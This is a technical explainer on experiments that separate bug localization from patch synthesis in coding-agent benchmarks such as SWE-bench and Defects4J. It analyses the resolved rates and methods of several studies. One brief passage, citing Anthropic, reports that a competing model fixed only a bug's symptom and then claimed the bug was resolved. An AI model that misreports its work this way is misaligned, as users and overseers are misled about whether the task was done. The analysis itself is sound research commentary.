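# Oracle-localization experiments: separating finding a bug from repairing it in coding agents

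## Two ways to separate finding a bug from repairing it

Automated program repair uses software to fix faults in other software. In its repository-level form, the repair system receives a written report of a problem (an issue) and the project's complete source code. It has to return a patch, which is a list of lines to delete and add, without being told which files to open. Most current systems rely on large language models. Some are pipelines, which use the model to carry out a fixed sequence of steps. Others are agents, in which the model chooses each next action, such as searching the code, editing a file or running a test.

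An attempt to fix a bug can fail because the system worked on the wrong part of the code, or because it found the right part and wrote a bad change. Localization is finding the files, functions or lines that must change, and patch synthesis is writing the change once the system has chosen where to edit. A single success rate combines the two, so it is little help in deciding whether to improve code search or code writing. In an oracle-localization experiment, researchers try to separate them by telling the system where the developers' own fix changed the code, without showing the fix, and counting how many more bugs the system then repairs.

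### SWE-bench and its subsets

Much of this work uses bugs from *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023). *SWE-bench* started with about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub and selected the merged ones that resolved a reported issue and changed the project's tests. It then kept only those that made at least one failing test pass, which left 2,294 tasks. The merged fix, called the gold patch, is the benchmark's reference answer. The average project has about 3,000 files and 438,000 lines, not counting tests, while the average gold patch edits 33 lines in three functions, or roughly one line in every 13,000.

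The repair system sees the issue and the code but not the tests. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that a patch must pass two sets of tests. Tests in the first set failed before the developers' fix and passed after it. Tests in the second set passed both before and after, and they catch damage to unrelated features. A patch that passes both sets counts as resolving the bug, even if it doesn't resemble the gold patch. The resolved rate is the share of bugs resolved this way.

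SWE-bench Lite is a subset of 300 tasks that Jimenez and colleagues chose to be more self-contained and to focus on functional bug fixes. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that OpenAI made with the benchmark's creators to remove unfair tasks. Ninety-three software developers screened 1,699 tasks, with three developers reviewing each one. A serious complaint from any of the three was enough to discard a task, and the screening removed 68.3% of them. Both subsets consist mostly of short tasks, with fewer than a tenth rated at over an hour's work. Verified also makes the search fairly narrow. *From Finding to Fixing* (Shi, Yang and Chen, 2026) reports that Verified's gold patches span 1.25 files on average, and only 14.2% span more than one.

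Scores on Verified are now close to the ceiling. In August 2024, OpenAI's best result with GPT-4o was 33.2%. By June 2026, R&D World (2026), a trade publication drawing on Anthropic's model documentation, listed 95.5% for Claude Mythos 5, 95.0% for Claude Fable 5 and 88.6% for Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published that July, still has a section on the benchmark.

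OpenAI had abandoned SWE-bench Verified by then. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious defects in 59.4% of the tasks. Some tests required details that the issue never mentioned, such as the name of a helper function, and others checked for behaviour that the issue had not asked for. OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the gold patch or the exact wording of certain tasks, so their training data had included some of the answers. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own evaluations, labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page, though it had earlier estimated an error rate of only 5–10%.

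The audit is hard to reconcile with recent scores. OpenAI's reviewers thought the 82 defective tasks, about a sixth of the benchmark, were extremely difficult or impossible to solve. Yet a model that scores 95.5% fails only 22 or 23 tasks, so it must pass at least 59 of those 82. The model may have memorized the gold patches or guessed well about a project's habits, or the reviewers may have been too strict.

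The obvious replacement, SWE-bench Pro, has similar problems. OpenAI recommended this newer set, which has larger changes, but withdrew the advice in July 2026, when OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, complains that OpenAI published these findings without labels for the individual tasks, so outsiders cannot rescore the benchmark. Anthropic takes a milder position on memorization, stating in a footnote reproduced in *Incomparable SWE-bench Pro Scores* that Claude Opus 4.7 keeps its lead over its predecessor when every problem that shows signs of memorization is excluded.

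The contamination is a particular problem for localization experiments because the models reproduced locations as well as code. Gemini 3 Flash produced the file and line numbers of the fix from just a task's identification number. A model that has already memorized the location gains little from being told it, so the benchmark may understate how much localization helps on unfamiliar code. A model that has memorized the whole patch also makes repair look easier than it is. Comparing one model with itself on the same bugs removes part of the problem, though Shi and colleagues concede that earlier exposure may still alter the benefit they measure.

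### Reading a location off the gold patch

A patch file records the places it changes, so a short program can turn a gold patch into a gold location, meaning the files, functions or lines that the patch edits. In *Beyond Localization*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) split the patch into separate blocks of changes, map each block to the code before the fix, and give the repair system only the file path and line range, not the replacement code. In *Loc2Repair*, Al Awad and Ivanov (2026) provide a coarser location, the list of files that the gold patch modified. Whether a location specifies files, functions or lines is called its granularity.

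One Verified task comes from Django, a framework for building websites. The issue is that the login method `ModelBackend.authenticate()` queries the database even when there is no username. OpenAI prints the gold patch. The gold file is `django/contrib/auth/backends.py`, the gold function is `authenticate`, and the patch covers a block of six existing lines beginning at line 39. The developers inserted two lines into that block that make the method return early if the username or the password is missing.

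The fix only inserts lines, so no existing line is "the buggy line", and a line-level gold location can only be the area around the insertion. In a second Django task, the fix changes the end of a text pattern in two username validators. Both edited lines are in a class body, outside any function, so the fix has no function-level location. Shi and colleagues found that 20.0% of Verified's gold patches only insert lines, and that 8.2% change nothing inside an existing function.

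The gold location is also only one team's choice of where to make the repair. Shi and colleagues examined cases in which the same model had produced two or more successful patches for the same Verified bug. The patches touched different lines in 39.3% of these cases and different files in 11.6%. A system that misses the gold location may still have found a place where the bug can be fixed. A very precise location also gives away part of the repair. For example, someone who knows that the login fix belongs between the username lookup and the database query already knows much of what the fix must do.

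### Ordinary runs and interventions

The cheaper method is observational and needs no new runs. A researcher takes ordinary, unaided attempts and marks each bug as located if the system picked out the gold location, and as repaired if its patch passed the hidden tests. The resolved rate among the located bugs alone is the conditional repair rate. Writing L for located and R for repaired, this is P(R|L), the probability of repair given location, and the overall resolved rate splits into two parts:

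P(R) = P(L) × P(R|L) + P(not L) × P(R|not L)

The equation is an identity, so it holds for any set of runs. The last term can be nonzero because a patch elsewhere in the code can pass the tests.

The other method is interventional. Experimenters give the system the gold location of every bug, rerun it, and compare the results with the original run. Al Awad and Ivanov describe this as varying localization while holding repair fixed. The model, computing environment and scoring stay the same in both runs, and only the information about where to look differs.

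The table below applies both methods to 100 bugs. All its numbers are invented; real ones for three pipelines come later.

| Bugs (invented figures) | Number | Repaired unaided | Repaired with gold location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Located by the system itself | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| Not located | 40 | 2 | 10 |
| All | 100 | 32 | 40 |

In the unaided run, P(L) is 0.6, P(R|L) is 30/60 = 0.5, and P(R|not L) is 2/40 = 0.05. The formula gives 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.32, which matches the 32 repairs in the bottom row. From these figures alone, localization looks like the larger problem, because 38 of the 68 failures are on bugs that the system never located. If the system had located all 100 bugs and still repaired half of them, it would have made 18 more repairs. But these figures don't show that it would repair the bugs it missed at the same rate as the bugs it located.

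The rerun gives 40 repairs, a gain of 8. The 40 bugs that the system could not find were also harder to fix. When given their locations, it repaired a quarter of them, compared with half of the others. The repair rate after the intervention is therefore 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.40. It would have equalled the conditional repair rate of 0.5 only if the missed bugs, once located, had been as easy to fix as the found ones.

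There is good reason to doubt that they are. An issue that quotes the error message and names the faulty function makes the bug trivial to find and often makes the repair obvious too, while a fault whose symptom appears far from its origin is hard to find and to repair. In their agent runs, Shi and colleagues found that agents working without help more often fixed the bugs whose locations a separate tool had ranked correctly. P(R|L) therefore describes a favourable selection of bugs, and using it to predict what perfect localization would achieve will usually overstate the benefit.

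The supplied-location rate could also exceed P(R|L), for either of two reasons. Researchers often count a bug as located when the system has found any one of several gold locations, whereas the intervention supplies all of them. An agent that starts in the right file also has more time left for the repair.

The weakness of interventions is that they rarely change only the location. Zhao and colleagues insert the gold lines into each pipeline's list of candidates. The pipeline builds its prompt (the text the model reads) from that list, so the model may see different code in a different order. Al Awad and Ivanov present the gold files as high-confidence starting points but leave the agent free to look elsewhere, so they measure the effect of a hint that the agent might not follow. Even so, a rerun gives more direct evidence of the benefit of better localization, while ordinary runs are better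 for showing where attempts failed.

### Location, cause and fix

Both methods treat everything after localization as one step, but that step includes both diagnosing the cause and writing the fix. In the Django login bug, the location is the `authenticate` method, the cause is that the method queries the database even when it has no username to look up, and the fix is to return before the query. A system could open the right method, misdiagnose the problem as an unhandled database error, and wrap the query in code that suppresses the error. It would have edited the gold function, but the unwanted query would still run. A system could also identify the cause and get the fix wrong, for example by placing the check after the query.

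Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* describes something close to the first of these mistakes. Anthropic says Opus 5 found the root cause of a real bug in a package manager (a tool that installs software), while a competing model fixed only the visible symptom and then reported the bug resolved. Knowing where to edit might not have helped the competing model. In their experiments, Shi and colleagues separate a bug's location from its cause. They supply the gold location and, separately, a description of the cause that is supposed to leave out where to edit and how to fix the bug.

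Some failures that remain when an agent is given the gold location are unrelated to diagnosing the bug or writing the fix. In one task from SymPy, a Python library for algebra, the developers' pull request resolved three separate issues, but the benchmark's description covers only one. OpenAI reports that models often repaired the described fault correctly and then failed the tests for the other two. An oracle-localization experiment would count these failures as located but not repaired, along with real errors in writing the patch. Verified has 82 known defective tasks, so they could account for a sizeable part of the failures that remain, particularly for strong systems that fail few tasks.

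### Paired wins and losses

Both runs of an interventional experiment cover the same bugs, so a researcher can compare the results bug by bug. A bug counts as a win if the system fixes it only when given the gold location, and as a loss if the system fixes it only without that location. The researcher excludes bugs with the same result in both runs because they provide no evidence about which condition is better.

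If the location made no difference, each remaining bug would be equally likely to be a win or a loss, like a fair coin toss. The exact McNemar test calculates the p-value, which is the probability that fair tosses would produce a split at least as lopsided as the one in the data. By convention, researchers take a p-value below 0.05 as evidence of a real difference.

In the invented experiment, repairs rose from 32 to 40. If that came from 8 wins and no losses, the p-value is 0.008, and chance is a poor explanation. If it came from 28 wins and 20 losses, the p-value is about 0.3, and the difference could easily be luck. The resolved rates are the same in both cases, so the better studies also report the wins and losses. Because the test does not measure the size of the benefit, they also give the change in the resolved rate with a margin of error.

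When an agent is given a bug's location, it normally repairs some bugs it had missed and fails on some it had repaired. In one of Shi and colleagues' comparisons, the agent received predicted localization, which comes from another tool and may be wrong. It gained 41 bugs and lost 44 out of 500, so 85 outcomes changed but the total fell by only three. The supplied code may have caused some of the losses, for instance by distracting the model from something else it needed to read. Many will be noise, because a language model can write a different patch each time it runs, and even two unaided runs of the same system would differ in which bugs they repaired. Noise also produces some of the wins, so the number of wins alone does not show how many bugs the location helped repair. Wins minus losses is a safer estimate of the location's effect.

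## Early experiments that supplied the bug's location

Researchers were giving bug locations to repair tools before language models could work on whole projects. These tools received a program and its tests, at least one of which failed, rather than a written issue, and had to change the code until every test passed. Many papers measured them on Defects4J, a benchmark whose version 1.2.0 has 395 real bugs from six Java projects, with the developers' fix for each bug.

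These tools used the tests to guess where the fault was. A program called GZoltar ran the tests and recorded which statements each one executed. A formula then scored every statement by how closely it was associated with failure. The usual choice was the Ochiai formula:

score(s) = f / √((f + p) × F)

Here f and p are the numbers of failing and passing tests that executed statement s, and F is the total number of failing tests. If only one test fails, a statement that only this test executes scores 1, while a statement that three passing tests also execute scores 1/√4 = 0.5. The repair tool worked down the ranked list, trying changes at each statement, and stopped when a patch passed all the tests or time ran out.

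The tool could see the tests and fit its patch to them, so a patch could pass the tests and still be wrong. Researchers therefore called a patch that passed "plausible", and called it "correct" only if they manually judged it equivalent to the developers' fix.

### Java tools with different starting information

Liu, Koyuncu and colleagues (2018), in *You Cannot Fix What You Cannot Find!*, compared the localization methods of 14 tools that had published results on Defects4J. Most used GZoltar with Ochiai, but the details varied a lot. HDRepair's developers assumed the faulty method (Java's term for a function) was already known, so the tool only had to rank the lines inside it. SimFix used a newer version of GZoltar than the others, and ssFix first tried the statements listed in a crash report. SketchFix considered the 50 most suspicious statements, while ELIXIR considered up to 200. Researchers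 still ranked the tools by how many bugs they fixed, without discussing how much these differences contributed.

Liu and colleagues then checked how many bugs the standard localizer could find at all. They used a lenient criterion, counting a bug with several faulty lines as found if the localizer found any one of them.

| Where the faulty code appeared in the Ochiai ranking | File | Method | Line |
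|---|---|---|---|
| First, GZoltar 0.1.1 | 173 | 102 | 45 |
| In the top ten, GZoltar 0.1.1 | 244 | 184 | 140 |
| Anywhere, GZoltar 0.1.1 | 344 | 268 | 263 |
| Anywhere, GZoltar 1.6.0 | 374 | 325 | 321 |

With the common version, 0.1.1, the faulty line was missing from the list for 132 of the 395 bugs, a third of the benchmark. It ranked first for only 45 bugs, and six other scoring formulas did no better. The newer version included the faulty line for 58 more bugs, so SimFix could attempt bugs that most competing tools could not. But it ranked the faulty line first for only 38 bugs.

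Counting only the 263 bugs that the common version could locate changes the ranking of the tools. ELIXIR's published total of 26 correct fixes put it ahead of FixMiner, which had 25, but on the locatable bugs ELIXIR has 20 and FixMiner still has 25. The recount somewhat undervalues any tool whose main contribution is better localization, but it shows that the published totals mixed the ability to find bugs with the ability to repair them.

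### One tool with progressively better locations

To measure the effect directly, Liu and colleagues built a simple repair tool, kPAR, and ran it on the same bugs with four levels of help. kPAR applies six common kinds of fix that could be learned from past patches, and it ran for up to three hours on each bug.

| Location supplied to kPAR | Bugs with a correct patch | Bugs with any patch that passed the tests |
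|---|---|---|
| None (standard localizer only) | 18 | 49 |
| Faulty file | 22 | 48 |
| Faulty method | 23 | 49 |
| Faulty lines | 36 | 55 |

Giving kPAR the exact buggy lines doubled the number of bugs it fixed correctly. Every bug it fixed with less location information it also fixed with more, so compared with no help, the exact lines gained 18 fixes and lost none (exact McNemar test, p < 0.00001).

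Knowing the file let kPAR fix four more bugs. For two of them, the localizer had ranked the faulty line so low that kPAR ran out of time before reaching it. For the other two, kPAR had changed a line that wasn't faulty, and because the patch happened to pass the tests, it stopped before reaching the real fault.

The large jump from method to line is partly a result of how the experimenters supplied the location. In the file and method conditions, they filtered the localizer's list to keep only the lines in the right file or method, so any faulty line the localizer had missed was still missing. In the line condition, they discarded the list and supplied the faulty lines themselves. Seven of the 13 bugs gained at that step were ones the localizer had never listed, so the jump doesn't show that knowing the line is that much more useful to a repair tool than knowing the method.

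Three more of the 13 bugs needed changes in several places. One of them, from a charting library, had four faulty places, and kPAR could repair each one separately. But it tried one change at a time, and any single repair left three tests failing, so it discarded each repair.

If the researchers had judged patches only by whether they passed the tests, as SWE-bench does, the gain would have been 6 bugs instead of 18. The number of bugs with a passing but incorrect patch fell from 31 to 19 when kPAR had the exact lines, so much of the benefit came from avoiding false repairs. The manual check may also have slightly favoured the aided runs. A tool confined to the lines the developers changed is more likely to write a patch that resembles their fix, and a judge could reject a valid repair made elsewhere. Renzullo, Reiter and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Program Repair*, call this way of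 defining correctness "extraordinarily strict".

Even with the exact lines, kPAR failed on 359 of the 395 bugs because its six kinds of fix were too few. A later tool from the same group suggests that a larger set of fixes helps. *TBar* (Liu, Koyuncu and colleagues, 2019) collected 35 fix patterns from earlier research and applied them to the same benchmark. The tool correctly fixed 43 bugs with an ordinary localizer and 74 with perfect localization. It therefore fixed more bugs without help than kPAR did with the exact lines, and it also gained more from being told the location (31 bugs, against 18). The two tools may differ in other ways, but it makes sense that a location is more useful to a system that can write more of the patches it needs.

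### Why the published comparisons were unfair

SimFix had the highest published total among the 14 tools, with 34 correct fixes. kPAR's 18 unaided fixes would have placed it joint eighth, and its 36 fixes with the exact lines supplied would have placed it first. It wrote patches the same way in both runs, so a reader who saw only the totals would have mistaken the effect of the extra information for a better way of repairing code. HDRepair had the same kind of advantage, but a smaller one, because its developers supplied only the method containing the bug, not the exact line.

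Liu and colleagues recommended that researchers publish their localization settings. They also recommended testing new ways of writing patches with perfect localization, but testing complete repair tools with no assumptions about the bug's location. Some of the same researchers later reran 16 Java tools with identical localization settings in *On the Efficiency of Test Suite based Program Repair* (Liu, Bissyandé and colleagues, 2020). They left out three tools, including HDRepair, that needed to be given the faulty method.

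Researchers didn't agree on whether to give repair tools the bug's location. *Neural Program Repair with Execution-based Backpropagation* (2021) assumes perfect localization in its main comparison because most of the leading tools had published results only for that setting. Renzullo and colleagues reviewed 118 papers published between 2018 and September 2023 and found that some tools located the bug themselves, others started from the line a human had changed to fix it, and a few reported results for both. Tools based on neural networks usually started from the human's line, so their scores measured patch synthesis and would have been lower on a bug that nobody had located yet.

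### Gold files in the original SWE-bench paper

SWE-bench changed the search problem by giving the system a written issue instead of a failing test. A project is also far too long for one prompt, so Jimenez and colleagues had to choose which files to show the models. Their realistic method was BM25, a standard search formula that ranks files by the words they share with the issue, giving rare words more weight. They added each file's path to its text so that an issue naming a file would match it, then filled the prompt with the highest-ranked files that fit.

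For comparison they ran an "oracle" condition, in which the prompt contained the complete text of the gold files and no other source files. In a third condition they trimmed the gold files, keeping only the lines that the gold patch edited and 15 lines on either side. In every condition the model read a single prompt and wrote a single patch. These are the resolved rates:

| Model | Files chosen by BM25 | Whole gold files | Trimmed gold files |
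|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 3.79% | – | 9.39% |
| Claude 2 | 1.96% | 4.80% | 5.93% |
| GPT-4 | 0.00% (574 tasks) | 1.74% (574 tasks) | 3.40% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 0.17% | 0.52% | 1.09% |
| SWE-Llama 13b | 0.70% | 3.97% | – |
| SWE-Llama 7b | 0.70% | 3.01% | – |

The GPT-4 row is the least reliable. To save money, the researchers ran GPT-4 on a random quarter of the benchmark for the first two conditions. In the text, they also give its rate with whole gold files as 1.3%, which disagrees with their table.

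Claude 2 repaired 4.8% of tasks when it had the gold files, about two and a half times the 1.96% it repaired with files chosen by BM25. At the prompt length where Claude 2 did best, about 13,000 tokens (word fragments), BM25 found at least one gold file for only 34.8% of tasks. If all of Claude 2's repairs with BM25 were on those tasks, it repaired about 5.6% of them (1.96/34.8). That is slightly higher than its rate with the gold files, as one would expect if the bugs that BM25 could locate were also somewhat easier to fix.

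The gain for the two SWE-Llama models is larger but harder to interpret. Jimenez and colleagues trained these models on prompts containing only gold files, so the models learned to edit every file they saw. With BM25, most files in the prompt needed no edit, so the models' low scores reflect this mismatch as well as poor localization.

Some of the benefit also came from the mechanics of writing a patch. A patch file has to match the existing code closely enough for a program to apply it, which is difficult for a model that hasn't seen the file. Claude 2's patches could be applied for 43% of tasks with BM25, 63% with whole gold files and 68% with trimmed ones. When a patch failed to apply, the task counted as a failure even if the idea behind the patch was sound.

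### Why trimming the gold files helped

Trimming the gold files raised the resolved rate of all three models that Jimenez and colleagues tested with both versions. One reason is that shorter prompts allow more tasks to fit within a model's context window, the most text it can read at once. ChatGPT-3.5 produced patches for 1,262 of the 2,294 tasks with whole gold files and for 1,811 with trimmed ones, and tasks without a patch counted as failures. Its overall rate doubled, but its rate among attempted tasks rose only from about 1.0% to 1.4%. Prompt length matters less for Claude 2, which had a much larger window. Its rate among attempted tasks rose from 5.1% to 6.1%.

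Irrelevant code may also have distracted the models. When the researchers raised the BM25 limit from 13,000 to 50,000 tokens, the share of tasks with at least one gold file in the prompt rose from 35% to 58%, but Claude 2's resolved rate fell from 1.96% to 1.22%.

Trimming also reveals more of the bug's location. A model given a whole gold file still has to find the right function among perhaps a thousand lines, while a model given a 30-line window around each edit has little code to search. The experiment removed irrelevant code and supplied a near line-level location in the same step, so it cannot separate the two effects. Trimming also removed code that might have been useful, such as helper functions elsewhere in the file. Later experiments varied the amount of surrounding code more carefully.

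Locating the right function often wasn't enough. In one task from Sphinx, a documentation generator, the prompt contained 1,558 lines and SWE-Llama edited the correct function. But it wrote the function as if a certain setting were always on, so a test that turned the setting off failed. Jimenez and colleagues also examined the test results for 1,078 of the patches that Claude 2 wrote when given whole gold files. Of these, 907 (84%) passed none of the tests that the fix was supposed to make pass. Some failures were due to flaws in the benchmark, because the full set still included the unfair tasks that OpenAI later screened out. But even if two-thirds of the tasks were unfair, Claude 2 repaired at most about 15% of the fair ones, so patch synthesis was clearly a severe limit for these models.

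The 2023 scores are long out of date, since the best models now exceed 95% on SWE-bench Verified. Verified is a cleaner set of tasks than the full benchmark, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but the difference in tasks could not explain a rise from 2%. The early experiments are useful mainly for their design, and their results are weak evidence of how much a current model would gain from the gold files.

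Neither experiment tested a system that could investigate a bug for itself. kPAR ran the tests to check each patch, but it followed a fixed list and could not read other code to diagnose the bug. The SWE-bench models could not open other files or run anything, so they could not recover from being given the wrong files, or test a patch and try again. An agent can do all of these things, and might have found a supplied location without help. Later experiments, including *ORACLE-SWE* (2026), gave gold locations to such agents.

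## Agentless with wrong locations corrected stage by stage

*Agentless* (Xia, Deng and colleagues, 2024) showed that a repair system can search a project without being an agent. With GPT-4o, its pipeline resolved 96 of the 300 bugs in SWE-bench Lite, more than any open-source agent at the time, at an average cost of $0.70 per bug.

### From the issue to a submitted patch

Agentless locates files first. It gives the model the issue and an indented list of folder and file names, without any code, and the model lists the files most likely to need changing. A separate search skips folders that the model marks as irrelevant, splits the remaining files into chunks of code, and looks for chunks close in meaning to the issue. Agentless combines the two results and keeps three files.

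The next stage picks out classes, functions and variables. Three whole files can run to thousands of lines, so the model first reads only a skeleton of each, which has the class and function headings without the code inside them. The model lists the elements worth examining, reads their full code, and chooses which lines, functions or classes to edit. Agentless makes this last choice four times with some randomness, producing four sets of edit locations.

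For each of the four sets, the model reads the chosen code with ten lines on either side and writes ten patches, so each bug gets 40 candidates. Each patch contains a piece of existing code and its replacement, so the model doesn't have to rewrite whole functions.

Agentless can submit only one of the 40 patches. It runs the project's existing tests, leaving out any that the model expects a correct fix to change, and keeps the patches that break the fewest. It then runs a test that the model wrote to reproduce the bug and keeps the patches that pass. If none do, it ignores that test. Finally, it submits the remaining patch that the model wrote most often, ignoring differences in spacing and comments.

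Xia and colleagues measured how often the gold location survived as the search narrowed:

| After choosing | Bugs with the gold location still included | Average lines of code kept |
|---|---|---|
| Files | 81.7% | 3,424 |
| Elements | 58.3% | 698 |
| Edit locations (four sets combined) | 56.3% | 342 |

Most of the loss happens when the model chooses elements, a step that loses 70 of the 300 bugs. Keeping more code does not easily fix this. Agentless resolved 85 bugs when Xia and colleagues merged the four sets of edit locations into one longer prompt, and 96 when it used the sets separately.

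Agentless loses another 30 repairs at the end, when it chooses which patch to submit. For 126 bugs, at least one of the 40 patches would have passed the benchmark's tests, but Agentless submitted a passing patch for only 96. Selection depends heavily on the reproduction test. Voting alone gave 77 repairs, adding the existing tests gave 81, and adding the reproduction test gave 96.

### Better localizers in the same pipeline

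Each stage of Agentless passes the next one a list in a fixed format. A researcher can replace that list with another tool's output, or with the gold answer, and run the later stages unchanged. An agent has no such clean place to make the replacement, because it mixes searching with editing and may revise the location halfway through a repair.

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used this property in *OrcaLoca* to test an agent that only searches. OrcaLoca explores a map of how a project's functions and classes are connected. Yu and colleagues passed its results to the repair stages of Agentless 1.5, a later version of the pipeline. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OrcaLoca's list contained every gold function for 65.33% of Lite bugs, and the combined system resolved 41.00%. When they ran Agentless 1.5 with its own localizer, the figures were 58.67% and 34.67%.

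OrcaLoca located 20 more bugs, and the combined system repaired 19 more. That is implausibly close to one repair for each newly located bug, so part of the gain probably has other causes. Yu and colleagues changed more than the location, because they also supplied code that the chosen functions depend on. Their baseline was also weak. The public leaderboard, as reproduced in *UTBoost* (2025), a study of SWE-bench's tests, lists Agentless 1.5 with the same model at 40.67%, one bug behind OrcaLoca. Yu and colleagues suspect that the script the Agentless team shared for reproducing its results was out of date.

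*BLAGENT* (Al Mamun and Uddin, 2026) made a cleaner comparison by replacing only Agentless's file stage. BLAgent rewrites the issue as two search queries, one about the code involved and one about the faulty behaviour. An agent then ranks up to 15 of the files these queries find. With OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B used for both localizers, BLAgent ranked the gold file in its top three for 92.3% of Lite bugs, against 81.7% for Agentless's own method. In the best of three runs, Agentless resolved 115 bugs with BLAgent and 96 without it.

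They also list, for each run, the bugs that the pipeline fixed with only one of the two localizers, and how often the other localizer had missed the gold file. These are the totals over three runs, so the same bug can count up to three times:

| | Fixed only with BLAgent | Fixed only with Agentless's localizer |
|---|---|---|
| Other localizer missed the gold file | 40 | 2 |
| Other localizer had the gold file | 52 | 53 |
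| Total | 92 | 55 |

Where the other localizer already had the gold file, wins and losses cancel almost exactly, as expected if they were due to chance. Nearly all of the net gain comes from bugs whose file Agentless had missed. This is good evidence that finding the right file causes repairs, although Al Mamun and Uddin overstate it slightly when they write that most of BLAgent's unique repairs were for such bugs, since the share was 40 of 92.

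The 40 repairs average about 13 per run. BLAgent located roughly 32 more bugs than Agentless did, so the pipeline repaired about two in five of the bugs it could not have reached before.

*RGFL* (Sepidband, Taherkhani and colleagues, 2026) replaced the element stage too. Its localizer, also called RGFL, has the model explain, one file or element at a time, what the code does and how it might relate to the bug. The model then ranks the candidates using these explanations instead of the code. The paper tested the pipeline with Gemini 2.5 Pro on the 500 bugs of SWE-bench Verified and left the line and repair stages unchanged.

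| Localizer | Element list exactly matches the gold elements | Bugs resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Agentless for files and elements | 36% | 258 |
| RGFL for files, Agentless for elements | 41% | 279 |
| RGFL for files and elements | 69% | 291 |

Between the second and third rows, about 140 more bugs had an exactly correct element list, but the pipeline repaired only 12 more. The exact-match measure exaggerates the improvement because it counts a list with the gold function and one unnecessary element as wrong, even though the repair stage can still use it. Even so, much better element lists led to few additional repairs.

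### Gold locations for the 209 failures

With RGFL's localizer, the pipeline still failed on 209 bugs. Sepidband and colleagues checked its locations against the gold patches and found a wrong file in 28 failures, a wrong element in 111 and a wrong line in 175. All 28 failures with a wrong file also had a wrong element and a wrong line. Every location was right in 21 failures.

They then replaced the wrong locations with gold ones and reran the later stages:

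| Locations supplied | Failures with an error at this level | Repaired after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Gold files | 28 | 14 (50%) |
| Gold files and elements | 111 | 29 (26%) |
| Gold files, elements and lines | 175 | 33 (19%) |

Sepidband and colleagues don't say how many different bugs these repairs cover. The number is 76 if no bug appears in more than one row, and 33 if the last row includes every bug from the first two. Gold locations therefore let Agentless fix between 16% and 36% of the bugs it had failed to fix, which would raise its total from 291 to between 324 and 367 of the 500 bugs.

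Some double counting seems likely. Of the 83 failures with the right file but a wrong element, 70 still failed when the pipeline had the gold elements, according to the paper. That leaves 13 repairs, so the other 16 in the second row must come from the 28 bugs with a wrong file. But the pipeline had already repaired 14 of those 28 with gold files alone, so at least two bugs must appear in both rows.

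Sepidband and colleagues conclude from the falling percentages that correcting a file helps most per bug, and that many of the remaining failures come from patch generation. The first conclusion fits the BLAgent result. A pipeline with the wrong files has almost no chance of writing the right patch. Once it had the gold files, it located the bugs within them well enough to repair half of them. But few bugs with wrong files were left, so correcting the files added only 14 repairs.

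Line-level errors are often less serious. The repair prompt includes ten lines on either side of each chosen location, so a location that is off by five lines still brings in the code that needs to change. Correcting such an error adds very little information, so the rescue rate should be low.

### A Django fix that needed less precise guidance

A more precise location can also make the repair harder. For 70 bugs, Agentless had found the right file but a wrong element, and it still failed when given the gold elements. When Sepidband and colleagues gave it the gold files without element or line locations, it repaired 9 of the 70 bugs.

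The fix for one of these bugs, in Django, adds the method `get_group_by_cols(self, alias=None)` to `django/db/models/expressions.py`. When the prompt directed the model to the gold elements, the model left out the `alias` parameter and the patch failed. It included the parameter, following the pattern of the surrounding code, when it was given the file without that guidance.

The gold elements correctly showed where to put the new method, but the model also needed context from the rest of the file on how similar cases were handled. Repairs that only add code may be especially prone to this problem, because the gold patch shows where the developers inserted code but not which existing code they used as an example. The Django failure was a mistake in patch synthesis, caused partly by how the experimenters supplied the location.

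Nine repairs out of 70 is a small number, and each rerun also gave the pipeline 40 fresh patches. The Django case is convincing because the change of context explains how the two patches differ. Without similar detail on the other eight bugs, it's hard to tell how many the pipeline would have fixed on another attempt with the gold elements.

### Two counts of where the pipeline fails

Al Mamun and Uddin traced failures through the same pipeline, but for the most part they did not correct them. They chose the run with BLAgent that had the fewest repairs. It resolved 102 bugs, produced no patch for 21, and submitted an unsuccessful patch for 177. They assigned each of the 177 to the first stage that went wrong. Sepidband and colleagues' overlapping counts can be rearranged in the same way:

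| First error | With BLAgent, on Lite | With RGFL, on Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong file | 19 (10.7%) | 28 (13%) |
| Right file, wrong function or element | 79 (44.6%) | 83 (40%) |
| Right function or element, wrong line | 47 (26.6%) | 77 (37%) |
| No location error | 32 (18.1%) | 21 (10%) |

The two breakdowns are similar despite the different models and benchmarks. In the BLAgent run, 158 of the 177 failures had the right file, so most went wrong at a later stage. Al Mamun and Uddin point out that about 82% of the failures involved some kind of location error, and they call localization a major bottleneck.

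The RGFL experiment gives a reason to doubt that step. Counted the same way, 90% of its failures involved a location error, yet supplying gold locations repaired at most 36% of them. A failed attempt can contain other errors besides the wrong location. BLAgent's 82% is therefore an upper limit on the share of failures that better localization could prevent, and the true figure may be far lower.

Al Mamun and Uddin's method of identifying line errors can also classify patch-synthesis errors as localization errors. They compared the first line changed by the submitted patch with the first line changed by the gold patch, and counted them as matching if they were within five lines of each other, or slightly further apart if the text was similar. If a model received the right lines but edited the wrong ones when writing the patch, its error would count as a localization failure.

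Some of the function errors were parsing failures rather than errors of judgement. For one SymPy bug, the model correctly named the method `Expr.__eq__` but put the file and the method on the same line, when Agentless expected them on separate lines. Agentless couldn't parse the answer and continued without a function. A more forgiving parser would help with a failure like this, whereas better code search would not.

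Al Mamun and Uddin did correct the location for one bug, a Django error in converting web responses to bytes. The pipeline had edited the code around line 309 of the gold file, but the fix belonged near line 229. When they supplied the correct line and reran the repair, they got a correct patch. They take this to show that accurate localization enables repair, and for this bug it probably did. But Sepidband and colleagues made the same kind of correction for 175 bugs and it worked for 33, so one success is weak evidence that correcting the other line errors would also work.

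### Whether the remaining failures come from patch synthesis

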